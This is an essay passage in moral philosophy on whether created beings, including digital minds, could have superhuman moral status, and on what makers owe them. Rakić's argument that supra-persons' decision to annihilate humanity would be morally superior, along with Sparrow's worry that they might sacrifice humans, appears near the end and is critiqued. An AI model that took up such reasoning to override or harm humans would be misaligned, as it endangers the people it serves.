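The model implies that nobody would outrank humans, and Douglas also objected to treating this as a reason to accept it. Humans would dislike being outranked, but that preference is self-interested and is not evidence about what moral status is. He added that anyone who adopts the model partly because it keeps humans from being outranked invites the suspicion of self-serving bias that DeGrazia wanted to avoid. DeGrazia's points about cruelty to animals and about humans with very limited mental capacities do not depend on that reason, so this objection does not affect them.

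### The utility monster

Robert Nozick gave the best-known example of unequal stakes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarians hold that people should maximize total well-being, so they seem to have to accept that everyone should end up "in the monster's maw".

Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick utility monsters and experience machines* (2019) explains the example in terms of income. Suppose an ordinary person loses 5 units of happiness by giving up £100, and the monster gains 50 by receiving it. Each such gift raises total happiness by 45 units, so people should keep giving until the loss from a gift equals the monster's gain, and they may starve before that happens. A unit of the monster's happiness counts as much as a unit of anyone else's, so the result does not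 depend on the monster having a higher status.

Some philosophers have doubted that a utility monster is possible. Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but observed that a vast population could produce the same result, since nothing limits how many lives there might be. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, avoids the need for such a life by defining the monster by how much its well-being responds to resources. A starving man gains a great deal from a loaf of bread even if his life has gone badly, while a woman whose life has gone very well may gain almost nothing from it. A utility monster would only have to keep gaining as the starving man does, however much it had already received, which is much easier to imagine than the life Parfit described.

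The name also makes the example sound worse than it may be. *Negative Utility Monsters* describes a long-lived, unkillable being that suffers immensely at every moment. Suppose some resources belong to nobody yet, and each share would help this being more than it would help anyone else. The utilitarian conclusion that the being should get them all seems much less embarrassing than in Nozick's version. Part of what repels people in Nozick's version may therefore be that the monster already seems to have plenty, or that others have to give up what is theirs. The example with unowned resources has neither feature. It supports the claim that very strong interests deserve great weight, but it does not support taking things from people who already have them.

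### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Shulman and Bostrom (2020; final version 2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish two kinds of being that could have superhuman moral claims. A "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and corresponds most closely to Nozick's monster. A "super-patient", which is the same as a supra-person, has superhuman moral status, so its interests would count for more than a human's equally strong interests. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries because fewer people dispute that they are possible.

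They expect such beings to be digital minds, conscious minds that run on computers, and they describe nine ways in which these could gain more from resources than humans do. One is speed. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than a person. Keeping such a mind running for one calendar year could then give it a thousand years of experience.

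A digital mind might also have stronger interests because it could have a wider range of pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal could improve those chances nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as the worst agonies, and perhaps bliss that no human brain could produce. Such a mind might also spend more of its time in pleasure, because boredom and tolerance need not dull the feeling.

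Digital minds would also be easy to copy. Given enough hardware, a few of them could become a population much larger than humanity within a human lifetime. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, while copying shows only that many individuals could together outweigh a human. The objection is right. Unlike the other routes, copying does not give any individual more to lose if, for example, it falls ill.

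Other routes include lower living costs, larger minds, and knowledge, achievement or friendship beyond the human range. Two more depend on the view that people are well off when they get what they want. A mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. It could instead have superhumanly strong preferences, but Shulman and Bostrom see a technical problem with this. Economists represent preferences by a utility function *u*, which assigns higher numbers to the options a person would choose. The function 1000*u* + 5 represents the same choices, so its larger numbers do not show that anyone wants anything a thousand times more. Comparing the strength of two beings' preferences requires a further assumption that puts them on a common scale.

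People who reject utilitarianism must still account for super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment may have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead distributes the money so that everyone benefits equally, most will go to the minds that live most cheaply. The energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2025 review essay, similarly argues that equality alone would have radical consequences if many artificial beings had the same rights as humans and their interests conflicted with ours.

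Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might also do very well, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% of it would exceed everything humans own today. But the compromise works only for things that can be divided, so it can't settle whether the maker should lose her arm.

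### Kagan's formula

The philosopher Shelly Kagan combines the two ways in which one being could have a stronger claim than another. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends a hierarchical view on which animals have moral standing but a lower status than people. He contrasts it with unitarianism, the view that animals and people have the same status. Kagan holds that if a typical human and a cow suffer equally severe harms, the human's harm is morally worse. His view can be written as a formula:

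moral weight = status × size of interest

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a painkiller and three patients. One is an ordinary person, one is a super-beneficiary with the same moral status as a person, and one is a super-patient with, say, three times that status.

| Patient | Status | Pain the dose would relieve | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Super-beneficiary | 1 | 30 | 30 |
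| Super-patient | 3 | 10 | 30 |

The super-beneficiary and the super-patient each have a claim three times as strong as the person's, but their claims differ once their pains change. If the dose would relieve 10 units for everyone, the super-beneficiary's weight falls to 10, the same as the person's, while the super-patient's stays at 30. If the dose would relieve 10 units for the person but only 4 for either of the others, the super-beneficiary's weight is 4, so the person comes first. The super-patient's weight is 12, so it still gets the dose, although it is in much less pain than the person. Higher status lets a smaller interest outweigh a larger one, which can't happen when only the strength of interests counts.

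On DeGrazia's interests model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, and only the size of their interests varies. Clarke and Savulescu explain that Peter Singer likewise asks people to give equal consideration to equal interests, whatever the species. He accepts that, on this view, some animals should have priority over some severely cognitively impaired humans, because those animals can suffer and enjoy more.

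Kagan's formula allows a status above 1. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he argues that beings could have higher status than people because the psychological capacities that give people their status could exist to a superhuman degree. The same reasoning seems to threaten equality among people. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, observes that anyone who believes in degrees of status must consider whether members of the same species, including ours, differ in status.

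Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, discusses Kagan's answer, which Kagan calls practical realism. On this view, moral rules have to suit the people who will use them, and people cannot measure one another's capacities precisely or apply thousands of ranks. Kagan therefore favours a hierarchy with only a few levels, in which ordinary differences between people do not affect status. Like a weak threshold, this leaves room for a level above people if the gap in capacities is large enough. But it makes human equality depend partly on the limits of human judgement, and many people would want a firmer basis.

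Kagan supports the status factor with an argument about distribution. A mouse's life contains far less well-being than a person's. If mice and people had equal status, and fairness required helping whoever was worse off, people might have to give up a great deal to improve the lives of mice. Kagan finds that implausible and concludes that mice must have lower status. Crummett (2020), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies that similar reasoning works equally well against Kagan's own view. In many stories, elves have minds much like ours but live for thousands of years. Humans would then be far worse off than elves without having lower status, so elves would have to give up a great deal for humans. Either that result is acceptable, in which case it is less clear why the result about mice is not, or it is unacceptable and lowering the status of mice does not solve the general problem.

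The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that Kagan counts the capacity for well-being twice. If a being can feel twice as much pain as a person, its interest in avoiding that pain may be twice as large. If the same capacity also doubles its status, its claim becomes four times as strong. Kagan could reply that one fact sometimes matters in two ways. A driver's drunkenness, for example, makes a crash more likely and also makes the driver more to blame for it. But the likelihood of a crash and the driver's blame are separate matters, and Kagan would need to explain what status adds that the size of the interest doesn't already cover. He has a better case if status depends on something other than the capacity for well-being, such as the capacity to reason and plan.

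### Beings that split and merge

Kagan's formula assumes we know how many beings there are. Schwitzgebel describes a third path to superhuman standing that arises when this assumption fails. The other two are having more of a human capacity and having an entirely new one. Future artificial persons might copy themselves, divide, overlap or merge, so it would be unclear how to apply the rule that each person counts once.

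His main example is a "fission-fusion monster", which can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge again, wholly or in part. It might deserve the consideration owed to one person, a hundred people or some number in between, and he thinks there may be no fact about which is right. People might count it as one for some purposes and give it more weight for others. He regards this as partly superhuman moral standing. His other example is a mass of overlapping minds that can do about as much as several humans but does not divide into separate persons. We could estimate how many humans it is worth, or treat it as a single being whose interests weigh more than one person's.

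The number matters most when a being can choose it. Suppose a rescue boat can reach either five swimmers or the monster, and the monster splits into a hundred copies while the captain is deciding. If the copies will merge again the next morning, it seems wrong to let five people drown for their sake. If they will go on to live a hundred separate lives, it seems much harder to count them as one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that in elections, someone who makes copies might have to share their own vote with them. That would stop anyone from winning by copying themselves, but a right not to be killed can't be divided as easily as a vote.

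The third path shows that two people who agree that all persons are equal could still disagree about how much consideration a created being should get, but it does not show that any being matters more than a person.

### The separateness of persons

The case for giving a super-beneficiary more assumes that its gains can make up for other people's losses. Nozick rejected this assumption. A student who skips a party to study for an exam gives something up for her own later benefit. Society does not make this kind of sacrifice, because, as Essential Scholars (2022) quotes him, "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." If others use one of these people for the general good, he loses something so that they can benefit.

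An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that comparing gains and losses requires no belief in a social entity, only the common belief that, for example, it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one, or for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly. Chappell, in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, considers the further complaint that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In the example, Connie has to choose which person to save and feels no more torn than if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person separately, not just the total. Connie would then have a distinct reason to save each person and could regret not saving the other.

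These replies successfully defend comparing one being's interests with another's, but they do not show that anyone may take from one being whatever would benefit another more. Nozick's objection is most convincing as a limit on how people may use one another, and it applies equally whether the beneficiary has stronger interests or higher status.

The objection is also weaker when the benefits go to one very needy being than when they are spread across a crowd. When a thousand people each gain a minute of pleasure from one man's agony, nobody gains as much as he loses. A super-beneficiary may gain far more than any contributor gives up. If it asks a million people for a pound each to save it from years of torment, each of them has a weaker complaint about paying than it has about being refused. So someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously could still think that the million people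 ought to pay.

### Whether less vulnerable beings would count for less

Gray (2020) argues in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that radically enhanced beings would have lower moral status than ordinary humans because they would be less vulnerable. Doctors already treat depression and Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, and scientists control neurons with light in experiments on mice. Gray imagines that later versions of this technology could let enhanced beings calm their fear or block their pain at will. He proposes that the more susceptible a being is to harm, the more protection others owe it and the higher its moral status.

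To support this, Gray describes a patient who needs an organ. Volunteers are ready to donate at two otherwise identical hospitals, one of which refuses to use anaesthetics and painkillers. The surgeons should take the organ from the donor at the other hospital, who will suffer less. Gray compares that donor to an enhanced being who can switch off pain, and concludes that the enhanced being should donate before an ordinary person. He also thinks enhanced passengers should be the last to board the lifeboats of a sinking ship, since they would feel neither terror nor the pain of freezing water. He adds that they would have experienced more in the same number of years, and so would have had more of their fair share of life.

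Gray uses the same idea to answer one of Buchanan's worries. Buchanan worries that enhanced beings might exclude ordinary people from social and economic life even without having higher moral status, as bridge players might leave out people who can play only Go Fish. Gray replies that enhanced beings could make themselves patient enough to keep playing the simpler game.

The best reply is that Gray's cases differ in what is at stake, not in status. The donor without an anaesthetic has a larger interest in avoiding the operation, which changes only the second factor in Kagan's formula. Gray thinks the ordinary person should be spared even if both donors had anaesthetics, because ordinary people are vulnerable in so many other ways. But if those vulnerabilities would make the operation worse for her, they are part of what she has at stake, and if they would not, it is hard to see why they should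 affect who donates.

Differences among humans also count against tying moral status to vulnerability. Gray mentions Jo Cameron, a 71-year-old woman who feels little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. If insensitivity to pain lowered moral status, she would seem to rank below other people, which hardly anyone would accept. Gray can answer that status changes only when someone becomes less vulnerable along many dimensions, and that Cameron is still like other humans in most of them. That answers the example but doesn't explain why status should depend on vulnerability at all. Many animals are also more vulnerable than humans, which would seem to give them higher status. Gray suspects that their inner lives are too limited for them to suffer the deepest kinds of loss, but he is willing to raise their status if that turns out to be wrong.

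Gray also assumes that greater mental powers would bring greater control over suffering. But a being could have a vast mental life without being able to switch off pain, and Shulman and Bostrom think designers might be able to make minds capable of worse misery than humans can feel. Even a being with perfect control over its fear would lose its whole future by dying, and if that future held centuries of rich experience, it could have more to lose than anyone else on the ship.

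## Whether to make such a being, and what its makers would owe it

Higher status or stronger interests would give everyone a reason to help a created being. Its maker may have a further reason, which is that she made it. Suppose Ruth and Omar each build a robot that thinks and feels as people do. The robots have the same moral status, and each will die this winter without a new battery, but the shop has only one left. Most people would expect whichever maker gets there first to buy it for their own robot. A maker can therefore owe more to a being she made than to another of equal status. If one robot had a higher status, both Ruth and Omar would have a reason to save that one.

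### What makers owe

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people who made beings like these robots would owe them more than they owe human strangers. They discuss artificial intelligences that reason as humans do and can feel joy and suffering. They argue for equal status from the premise that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Some possible artificial beings would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration.

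Schwitzgebel and Garza count only psychological and social differences as morally relevant, so a being's material matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. They imagine gradually replacing a person's natural parts with artificial ones without changing her mind or her relationships. No single replacement would take away any of her rights, so she would still have them when she was wholly artificial. They acknowledge that this assumes her consciousness would survive, and a sceptic who thinks it would fade will reject the example.

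If these beings have the same moral status as humans, any extra duty to them must come from something other than their status. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it comes from having made them. Someone who intentionally brings such a being into existence enters a social relationship with it and becomes responsible for its welfare. She must support it, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. She will probably also choose some of its features, perhaps even its usual level of happiness, and must not choose ones that doom it to pointless misery. People who buy or adopt such a being take on similar duties.

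They compare the maker's relationship to the being with that of an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's duties are usually too weak a model, though they might fit a being that can look after itself and willingly takes the job. A parent's duties fit better if the being needs support to survive and its maker shapes its character as it grows, but they fit less well if it has mature judgement from the start. A god's duties may be the best model when the maker controls nearly everything, as she would if the being lived in a simulated world where she could cause disasters, raise the dead or return to an earlier saved moment. In all three relationships, the stronger party owes more than people normally owe strangers.

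Schwitzgebel and Garza take their epigraph from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which the monster tells its maker, Victor Frankenstein, that his justice and affection are "most due" to it. The monster complains that Victor treats everyone else fairly and neglects the one being he made. It does not claim to rank above other people.

They also say that people might owe artificial beings more because those beings might be capable of more joy or better reasoning than humans. They are right to treat this as a separate reason. But their examples of what makers owe concern money, care and design. A duty to pay for a being's upkeep does not obviously include a duty to give it part of one's body.

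### Whether makers own what they make

Some people might conclude the opposite, that a created being owes its maker everything and so has no claim on her. Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate this with a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects to dying for a magazine, the owner calls it ungrateful and says it would never have lived without him.

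People sometimes defend eating humanely raised beef in the same way. They argue that a steer killed for meat has, on the whole, nothing to resent, because it lived happily for years and the rancher would not have raised it otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this works for steers. They reject it for beings with humanlike minds, and they compare the robot's owner to a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. The couple then decide they would rather have a boat than keep paying to raise him, cannot easily find anyone else to take him, and kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had expected to pay until he was 18. Nobody would accept this as an excuse for killing him, even though he may owe them his existence.

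The example shows that giving someone a good life does not entitle the giver to end it. It is convincing because the boy is a person, and people who are unsure about the steer are unsure how much moral status a steer has. If the argument from gratitude gets weaker as the status of the created being rises, it would be weakest against a supra-person.

John Locke gave the best-known account of ownership by making. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he held that humans are God's property because they are God's workmanship, and that they may therefore not destroy themselves or one another. He denied that parents own their children in the same way, because parents do not really make them. A father does not design his child's organs and usually has no idea how they work. Locke was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had defended the absolute power of kings by tracing it to the power of fathers.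 Locke held that parents' authority comes from their duty to feed and educate their children, who are God's workmanship, and that it ends when the children can reason for themselves.

This reply applies less clearly to a woman who designs a being part by part and understands how it works. Locke wrote that anyone who could make a living creature and give it a soul "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship". He thought it absurd for a human to claim such a power, but a successful designer might claim it.

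A follower of Locke could answer that a maker only rearranges materials that God made and relies on natural laws that God established. Someone who does not believe in God can instead answer that Locke's premise that makers own living creatures came from his beliefs about God's authority, and that without those beliefs it has little support for persons. A carpenter owns his chair because a chair has no claims of its own. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider it about as odious to give a humanlike being lower status because it is legally property as it was to do this to enslaved humans.

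Locke's account of parental authority is a better model. On that account, a maker could direct a created being only until it could reason for itself. If its mind far surpassed hers from the first day, she would never have that authority, though she might still have to support it.

### Causing a being to exist and causing it to need help

In the debate about abortion, some philosophers have argued that causing a being to exist can create a duty to support it with one's own body. Judith Jarvis Thomson had held that a pregnant woman need not let a fetus use her body, just as a person kidnapped and attached to a violinist who needs her kidneys need not stay attached. Her critics replied that the kidnapped person did nothing to cause the violinist's need, whereas a woman who has sex voluntarily knows that she may cause a fetus to exist that cannot live without her. According to this responsibility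 objection, if she becomes pregnant, she owes the fetus the support it needs, even if only her body can provide it.

The objection seems stronger against the maker of a supra-person than against a pregnant woman, because designing a mind is deliberate, while many pregnancies are accidents that the couple tried to prevent.

In *A Defense of Abortion* (2003), the philosopher David Boonin replied that the objection confuses two kinds of responsibility. One person may be responsible for the fact that another exists, or for the fact that the other, given that he exists, needs help. Boonin adapts the violinist case. A doctor's patient is about to die of a rare disease, and the only available drug will cure him but may destroy his kidneys several years later. The doctor gives him the drug, his kidneys later fail, and only she has the right blood type to keep him alive. He would not be alive to need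 help if she hadn't treated him, but Boonin denies that she must therefore lend him the use of her kidneys, because she never had a way to keep him both alive and healthy.

Boonin thinks a pregnant woman is in the same position. She may be responsible for the fetus's existence, but she could not have conceived one that did not need her, so she has not made it any needier than it had to be.

The doctor's position would be much worse if she could have used a drug without the side effect but chose the harmful one because it was cheaper. She would then have caused the patient's need as well as prolonged his life. Most people would think she owed him a great deal, and some might think she owed him the use of her kidneys.

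Whether Boonin's reply applies to a designer therefore depends on what else she could have done. If no being with such a mind could live without occasional grafts from its maker, she is like the doctor with only one drug. But suppose she could have given the same being a body that accepted laboratory tissue, and instead made it depend on tissue from her own arm to save money or to keep it loyal. She would then be responsible for its need, and Boonin's reply would not apply to her.

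The case is harder if a different design would have produced a different being. Perhaps this being's mind grew out of tissue that only the maker's arm can repair, and a self-sufficient design would have produced someone else. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If a being has a life worth living and could not have existed without a certain need, it is hard to say that being designed with that need made it worse off. The maker could then use Boonin's reply even though she had rejected several self-sufficient designs. This seems to excuse her too easily, because she knew that she could avoid creating a being that depended on anyone's arm, and she created one anyway.

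Schwitzgebel and Garza's duty to choose good features may explain part of what she did wrong, because a designer could breach it without making any particular being worse off. But as they state it, the duty rules out features that doom a being to pointless misery, and a being that has a rich life and one day needs a graft is not doomed to misery. To cover this case, they would need a stricter duty, perhaps one against creating dependence without a good reason.

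Ana and Vijay's son raises a different problem for Boonin. Ana and Vijay could not have had a child who needed nothing, so on Boonin's distinction they caused him to exist but did not cause his need. They still owed him food and shelter. A defender of Boonin can say that they accepted this duty by bringing him home and raising him, and that killing him was much worse than failing to help. But a couple whose baby is born on an uninhabited island must surely feed it, even though they have made no promises and nobody else can take the child.

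Boonin's distinction therefore limits the responsibility objection but does not defeat it. Creating someone who is bound to be needy seems to bring a duty of ordinary care, and creating someone who is needier than necessary brings a further duty to put things right. It is not clear that either duty requires the maker to give up an arm. A careless driver who crushes a stranger's arm owes the stranger compensation, but few people think surgeons may take the driver's arm to replace the stranger's.

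### Whether to make a supra-person at all

Someone who expects to have such heavy duties can avoid them by never making the being. Agar uses a similar argument against creating supra-persons, whom he calls "morally needy beings". Nobody has a duty to create them, and people can prevent their needs from arising by not creating them.

Agar assumes that supra-persons would treat persons exactly as morality allows and would come into society without any upheaval. He still expects persons to be worse off, because he thinks others could justly sacrifice them in more situations than before. Persons could not reasonably complain to the supra-persons about this, but they could complain to whoever created the supra-persons. He compares this to a famine caused by climate change in which a government shares out the remaining food fairly. The people who go hungry have no complaint against the government,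 but they do have one against those who let the shortage happen. He adds that the harm to persons is bad enough that even a moderate probability of it would make it wrong not to prevent it.

Supra-persons might also bring benefits, such as new medicines, but Agar doubts that persons would get enough of these benefits to make up for their losses. Rhesus monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, yet doctors would consider giving monkeys an expensive treatment for the disease only after every human patient had received it. Agar expects that supra-persons would likewise meet their own needs first.

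Douglas points out that this comparison is weak because humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that supra-persons would never mistreat persons. A fair comparison would be with monkeys in a world where humans always treated them as morality requires. If morality requires generous compensation for harm from experiments, monkeys in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed. Agar does not discuss how much compensation morality requires, so his prediction that persons would lose overall is less secure than he suggests.

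Douglas also denies that creating supra-persons would be wrong if persons did lose overall. He imagines a world with all the sentient animals that now exist but no persons. A godlike observer can add persons, who will often have rich and fulfilling lives but will make the lives of the other animals worse. Douglas finds it far from clear that adding them would be wrong, since the value of their lives might outweigh the harm. He adds that existing persons who became supra-persons would themselves benefit from the change if they remained the same individuals.

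Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, accuses Agar of favouring persons. He argues that even if supra-persons left persons worse off, this would show only that creating supra-persons was bad for persons. To show that it was bad overall, Agar would have to show that the benefits to supra-persons did not outweigh the losses to persons, and Persson thinks Agar merely assumes this.

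Agar gave what amounts to an answer later that year, when he replied to Persson's criticisms of his book *Humanity's End*. In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, Agar (2013) argues that even large benefits for radically enhanced people would not morally compensate for the victimisation of the unenhanced, who would be the worst off.

This principle is reasonable, and many people accept it when they object to policies that make the rich richer by making the poor poorer. But Douglas's animals would be worse off than the persons the observer could add, so the principle seems to forbid creating persons as well. Agar could accept that, or explain why the worst off matter more when they are persons. The animal example is not decisive either, because everyone who considers it is a person and has an interest in thinking that the observer should add persons.

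The disagreement depends largely on whether the good lives that new beings would have are a reason to create them. Persson and Douglas count those lives as a benefit. Agar can reply that if nobody creates supra-persons, no supra-person misses anything, whereas the persons made worse off by the creation of supra-persons actually exist and have a complaint. Agar's view will appeal more to someone who thinks a couple has no moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy, while Douglas's will probably appeal more to someone who thinks it would be a great loss if humanity peacefully died out.

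Wasserman raised a different doubt about Agar's argument. He questioned whether the burden of meeting supra-persons' needs would make it wrong to create them. Ordinary parenthood gives this doubt some support. A couple may knowingly have a child who will need decades of expensive care, and most people do not think they wrong the taxpayers who will help pay for it. However, such a child's needs have the same priority as other people's. If supra-persons' needs came before everyone else's, their makers would be imposing a much larger burden, and on people who had no say.

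Robert Sparrow agrees with Agar that it would be foolish to create supra-persons, but thinks Agar underestimates the danger. In *The perils of post-persons*, he argues that people should worry more about whether supra-persons would sacrifice them than about whether doing so would be justified. Humans abuse animals on an enormous scale even though the animals' suffering matters. They also exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. Sparrow suspects that this mistreatment even helps to mark humans as a superior class.

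He adds that supra-persons might come to regard humans as incapable of reasoning at all. Adults now deny children full standing in moral argument, although children can give some reasons. Beings that live for 100,000 years might similarly see a human as a gadfly that cannot hold a thought long enough to reason. The danger would then arise even if Buchanan is right that all persons are equal, because supra-persons would decide who counted as a person and could wrongly exclude humans.

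A more cautious reason for not making supra-persons, which requires no prediction of their behaviour, is that their moral status would be unclear. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that designers avoid making artificial beings of unclear status because they worry that people will respond to appearances. A passenger on a ship might save a charming robot that feels nothing and leave a stranger to drown, while people might neglect a being that suffers because it looks like a box. Philosophers disagree about whether a status higher than a person's is possible, so the makers of a candidate supra-person would not know whether they were wronging it by treating it as an equal or wronging everyone else by giving it priority.

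### Morally better successors

Other philosophers think people should create supra-persons, provided that they are morally better than humans. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, starts from the gap between what people believe they should do and what they do. He imagines boarding a bus, tired, and taking the last seat ahead of a heavily pregnant woman, even though he knows he should not. He argues that a being that always did what it believed to be right would differ from humans in kind and have a higher moral status. Buchanan would presumably answer, as he answered DeGrazia, that such a being would be more admirable but would not have a higher status.

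Rakić then argues that such beings would probably not destroy humanity. Humans have more qualms about wiping out chimpanzees or dogs than cockroaches, and more about killing animals for fur than for medical research. Morally better beings would presumably have stronger qualms about wiping out persons, although Rakić does not rule out that they would sacrifice some in rare cases. He also expects them to recognise an additional duty to their makers, because they would owe their existence to their makers' free choice.

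This duty runs in the opposite direction from the one Schwitzgebel and Garza describe. A child may feel grateful to his parents, but he did not ask to exist, and few people think he must repay them for it. A supra-person might also feel grateful to its makers, but gratitude would protect them only weakly if their interests conflicted with something it considered much more important.

Rakić claims to prove his conclusion with a second argument. Morally enhanced beings make better moral judgements than persons, and supra-persons as he defines them are morally enhanced. If supra-persons decided to annihilate humanity, their decision would therefore be morally superior to the human wish to survive. People have a duty to improve their moral judgements, so they have a duty to create supra-persons.

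The proof fails because Rakić defines moral enhancement as closing the gap between belief and action. A fanatic who always does what he believes to be right has closed that gap, but his beliefs may still be terrible. Even if supra-persons generally judged better than humans, they could be wrong in a particular case, just as an excellent doctor can misdiagnose a patient. A duty to improve one's own judgement is also different from a duty to create someone else with better judgement.

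Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, makes a more modest argument, which appeals to human self-interest. He expects morally superior beings to resemble the best humans, only more so. He takes his account of the best humans from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that moral exemplars are people whom others still admire after careful reflection, largely for their concern for others. One of her examples is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who hid Jews from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov and risked his life to bring them food and medicine. If the best humans put other people's interests before their own, supra-persons who were at least as good should do so too. They would be more likely to make sacrifices for humans than to use humans for their own benefit. They might also be better at preventing catastrophes such as severe climate change, so Crutchfield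 concludes that people should create them.

Crutchfield considers the objection that supra-persons might care only about one another, just as Socha might not have risked his life for chimpanzees. Crutchfield answers that beings with higher status tend to care about a wider range of others, since humans look after more kinds of animals than chimpanzees do, and some people devote their lives to it. But humans also farm and kill far more animals than chimpanzees could, and the same increase in mental power made both the wider concern and the greater harm possible.

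Moral goodness may also be harder to recognise than Crutchfield assumes. His other main example of a moral exemplar is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers live with people who have mental disabilities. People admired Vanier for decades, after a good deal of reflection, but in 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused several women. As Crutchfield could reply, people need morally better beings all the more if they are wrong about who the exemplars are. But people who cannot reliably recognise goodness in one another may not know how to build it.

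His conclusion is safest when applied to beings that really are morally better, since he defines them that way. A maker can learn little from it about the being she will actually get. If she did make a morally better being, the problem of the arm might not arise in practice, because a being that put her interests before its own could decline the graft even if it was entitled to it.

### Pregnancy and higher status

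Pregnancy is the ordinary way of making a person, and *A new argument on personhood, based on pregnancy* (Robinson, 2023) proposes that it gives the woman a higher status while it lasts. Robinson argues that if personhood is a threshold, there are reasons to recognise a second threshold above it, which women reach by becoming pregnant. Philosophers had previously looked for people above that threshold, or supra-persons, among those with technologically enhanced minds. Robinson is unsure how useful it would be to memorise hundreds of thousands of digits of pi, and notes that some people can already create a new human being.

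Her argument is about the status of the pregnant woman and does not depend on any view about the status of the fetus. She holds that a pregnant woman is more than one individual, that the survival of the species depends on pregnancy, and that justice requires others to recognise its burdens. The higher status would entitle pregnant women to better treatment to some extent, but not in every situation.

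Rea, in *Why the nuclear option?*, objects that Robinson does not need the idea of higher status. A being's status determines whether others have any obligations to it, and whether its claims take priority over those of other beings simply because of the kind of being it is. Because status has such powerful effects, Rea thinks philosophers should appeal to it only when they have a principled basis for doing so and cannot explain an obligation in any other way. The special consideration people owe pregnant women can be explained without it. Rakić should have left the bus seat for the heavily pregnant woman because standing is harder for her, and he would have had the same reason to leave it for someone of equal status with a broken leg.

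Other critics argued that Robinson misunderstands what moral status is. Some thought her proposal was unfair to women who want to become pregnant but cannot, since it would treat them worse when they are already disadvantaged. Others feared that it would lower the standing of women as a class by tying their value to reproduction. Robinson replied that nothing in the commentaries required her to revise her view.

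The fairness objection has some force, but it does not show that the proposal is false, since a real difference in status might have unwelcome effects. Robinson's reasons for the proposal are its weaker point. If a pregnant woman is more than one individual, she may deserve more consideration for the same reason that two people do, without having higher status. Her role in the survival of the species does not clearly raise her status either. Farmers also keep the species alive, and nobody thinks they have higher moral status while they do so. The burdens of pregnancy are a good reason to help her whether or not her status changes.

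Rea's rule also applies to the woman who made the supra-person. If she has a duty to help it because she made it and chose its needs, we can explain that duty without supposing that the being ranks above her. We would need to appeal to higher status only for duties that the history of its making cannot explain, such as a duty of strangers to put the being before one another.

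## Hypothetical cases about giving up part of one's body

Even if a maker owes the being she made more than a stranger does, she may not owe it her arm. Philosophers mostly work out what one person may ask of another's body by comparing invented cases in which everyone has the same moral status. They change one feature, such as how long a donor must stay attached to a patient or how many people a lost limb would save, and ask whether the verdict changes too. If it does, that feature probably matters morally.

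The comparison is informative only if little else changes. In Peter Singer's best-known example, a man passes a child drowning in a pond and must wade in, although he will ruin his clothes. Singer argued that well-off people must likewise give money to save the starving. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains, the two cases differ in several ways. The child is close by, the man can see whom he would save, and nobody else can help. Someone who accepts the duty at the pond but not the duty to donate could be responding to any of these differences. The example also can't show that anyone must give up more than their clothes. That would take a case in which a rescuer clearly had a duty to give up something like both legs, and people disagree about such cases.

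Even a well-controlled comparison produces only a judgment, which other people may not share. Someone who thinks it is permissible for a man to keep his arm and let a stranger die may have recognized a moral truth, or may simply not want to lose an arm.

### The violinist

In *A Defense of Abortion* (Thomson, 1971), a woman wakes up in bed beside a famous violinist, who is unconscious and has a fatal kidney disease. The Society of Music Lovers searched the medical records, found that only she has the right blood type to help, and kidnapped her. It then had his circulatory system plugged into hers, so that her kidneys clean his blood as well as her own. The hospital director tells her that he is sorry and would not have allowed this had he known, but that unplugging the violinist now would kill him. In nine months the violinist will have recovered and can safely be unplugged.

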